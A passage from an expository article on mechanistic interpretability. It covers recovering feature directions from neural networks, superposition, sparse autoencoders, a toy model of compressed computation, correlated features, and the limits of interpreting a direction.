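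The theorem covers inputs whose coordinates are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and noisy outputs from a polynomial of r projections. It assumes that r and the degree of the polynomial stay fixed as d grows. If the number of samples lies between d^p and d^(p+1), by a definite margin in the exponent, the method recovers the r-dimensional subspace, provided that

- the part of the polynomial up to degree p varies along all r directions, and
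- no single input coordinate carries too much of the subspace.

In experiments in 100 dimensions, the estimated subspace approached the true one while the prediction error was still large. Stretching the inputs along the estimated subspace and fitting again then improved both the subspace estimate and the predictions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method also works beyond the conditions of their theorem. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and it does not give the individual directions of a sum of neurons.

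### Are neuron directions features?

Researchers who study trained networks often look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, the hidden vector h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, and there are more directions than h has dimensions. Whether the feature values can be recovered from h depends on the decoder.

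Shi and colleagues discuss the case of two features in one dimension, h = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are non-negative and usually zero. Whenever at most one feature is active, ReLU(h) gives z₁ and ReLU(−h) gives z₂. If the features are independent and have equal variance, no linear decoder can explain more than half the variance of either one. A nonlinear decoder can therefore recover features that a linear one can't, as long as they are rarely active together.

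A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own coordinate.

A sparse autoencoder learns feature directions from a network's hidden vectors. It is itself a network with one hidden layer, usually with many more units than h has entries. It is trained to reproduce h while keeping only a few units active at a time. After training, each unit has a direction that it adds to the output when active.

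A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so its target function is the identity. Unlike the target functions in the earlier recovery problems, the identity is linear and therefore determines no directions. Any preference for one set of directions over another has to come from the data and the demand for few active units. Transcoders, a related method, instead reproduce the output of part of a network from that part's input, so the target function helps determine the directions, as it does when a student network imitates a teacher.

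Shi and colleagues caution that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature among several units. Korznikov and co-authors found in 2026 that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the directions reflect what the network computes.

Another approach decomposes the trained weights, rather than the hidden vectors, into a sum of components. The aim is to find components such that only a few are needed to explain the output on any given input. In a shallow network, the obvious components are single neurons, each with its input and output weights, but if a computation is spread over several neurons, a useful component has to combine parts of all of them.

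### More functions than neurons

In 2025, Braun and co-authors introduced a small model of compressed computation to test whether weight decomposition can find such components. Its hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. With one neuron per input, the network could handle only half of them.

The trained network did better than that, which seemed to show that inputs were sharing neurons. Bhagat and co-authors then found that the advantage came from how the inputs were mixed by the original model's residual connection, a path that carries them past the hidden layer. Without that connection, training on the squared error produced a network that computed about 50 of the functions well and ignored the rest.

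Changing the loss to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, does produce sharing. The network then computes all 100 functions about equally well. Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, and the output weights decode this pattern. On average, each neuron therefore responds strongly to between 10 and 14 inputs. The exact patterns matter little, since networks built from artificial patterns, with three adjustable numbers, came within 12 percent of the trained network's loss.

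In this model, the target function has 100 hidden directions, one along each input axis, while the trained network has only 50, each mixing a dozen or so inputs. A perfect recovery algorithm applied to the network would return the 50 mixed directions and none of the 100 axes, because it recovers the directions in the function the network computes.

The toy model does not contradict Liu's optimism about superposition, but it shows that the choice of which function to analyse matters a great deal. The trained network only approximates the target, and its outputs are systematically too small, so its error is larger than the tiny error Liu's theorem allows. One has to read the neurons in groups to get from the 50 directions to the 100 functions.

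### Correlated features

Features in real data also tend to occur together, which changes how networks arrange them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that overlap between features can also help, whereas most earlier work on superposition treated any overlap as noise. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. The words are the features, so the true features are known.

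If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, an autoencoder can give them similar directions, so that the presence of one word helps it reconstruct the other. This also allows smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues estimate that if an autoencoder keeps the words' directions apart and filters out the overlap, its squared weights must add up to roughly the number of words, for example 10,000. If it relies fully on the correlations, they need to add up to only the number of hidden dimensions, for example 1,000. Training with a penalty on large weights therefore favours the second solution.

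The angles between directions also depend on how much the network has to compress. With 12 features whose correlations follow a circle, a ReLU autoencoder with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the directions in a circle as well. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The features and their correlations were the same in every case.

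In the text model, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle by applying principal component analysis, a standard linear method, to the month words in the raw data. The circle reflects which months appear in the same passages, so the network could produce it without learning to reason about the calendar.

These results weaken the case for optimism in two ways. Related features may have directions only a few degrees apart, in which case Liu's guarantee requires far more resources and the risk of mistaking two directions for one increases. Correlated features may also be readable by a linear decoder. If later computation only adds up such linear readings, the result is a single linear function of the hidden vector, which is not enough to identify the separate directions.

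### What a direction does not supply

Researchers have to work out which human concept, if any, a direction corresponds to. Friedman and Stuetzle could interpret their air pollution direction as temperature minus wind speed because each input had a name. The coordinates of a hidden layer have no names, so researchers usually interpret a direction by looking at the inputs with the largest projections onto it. In modular addition, they also knew the task in advance, but they still described the same neurons in two ways.

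A direction's causal role in a deeper model is also unknown. Removing a term from a shallow network changes the output by exactly that term, but in a deep network, later layers may amplify the term, cancel it or make no use of it. Suppose the hidden layer represents two features that have the same value on every input in the data, and later layers use only one. The unused feature predicts the output just as well as the other, but changing it has no effect. Shi and colleagues therefore require an intervention for the strongest claims about a feature. Researchers must change the hidden vector along the feature's direction and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

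Finally, a reading may not hold for inputs unlike the data. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost equal on every input used to study the network |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|. The second term is then close to zero, so it ranks last, and the network appears to compute 2|x₁|. At (1, −1), the output would be 2 under this reading, but the network returns −2.
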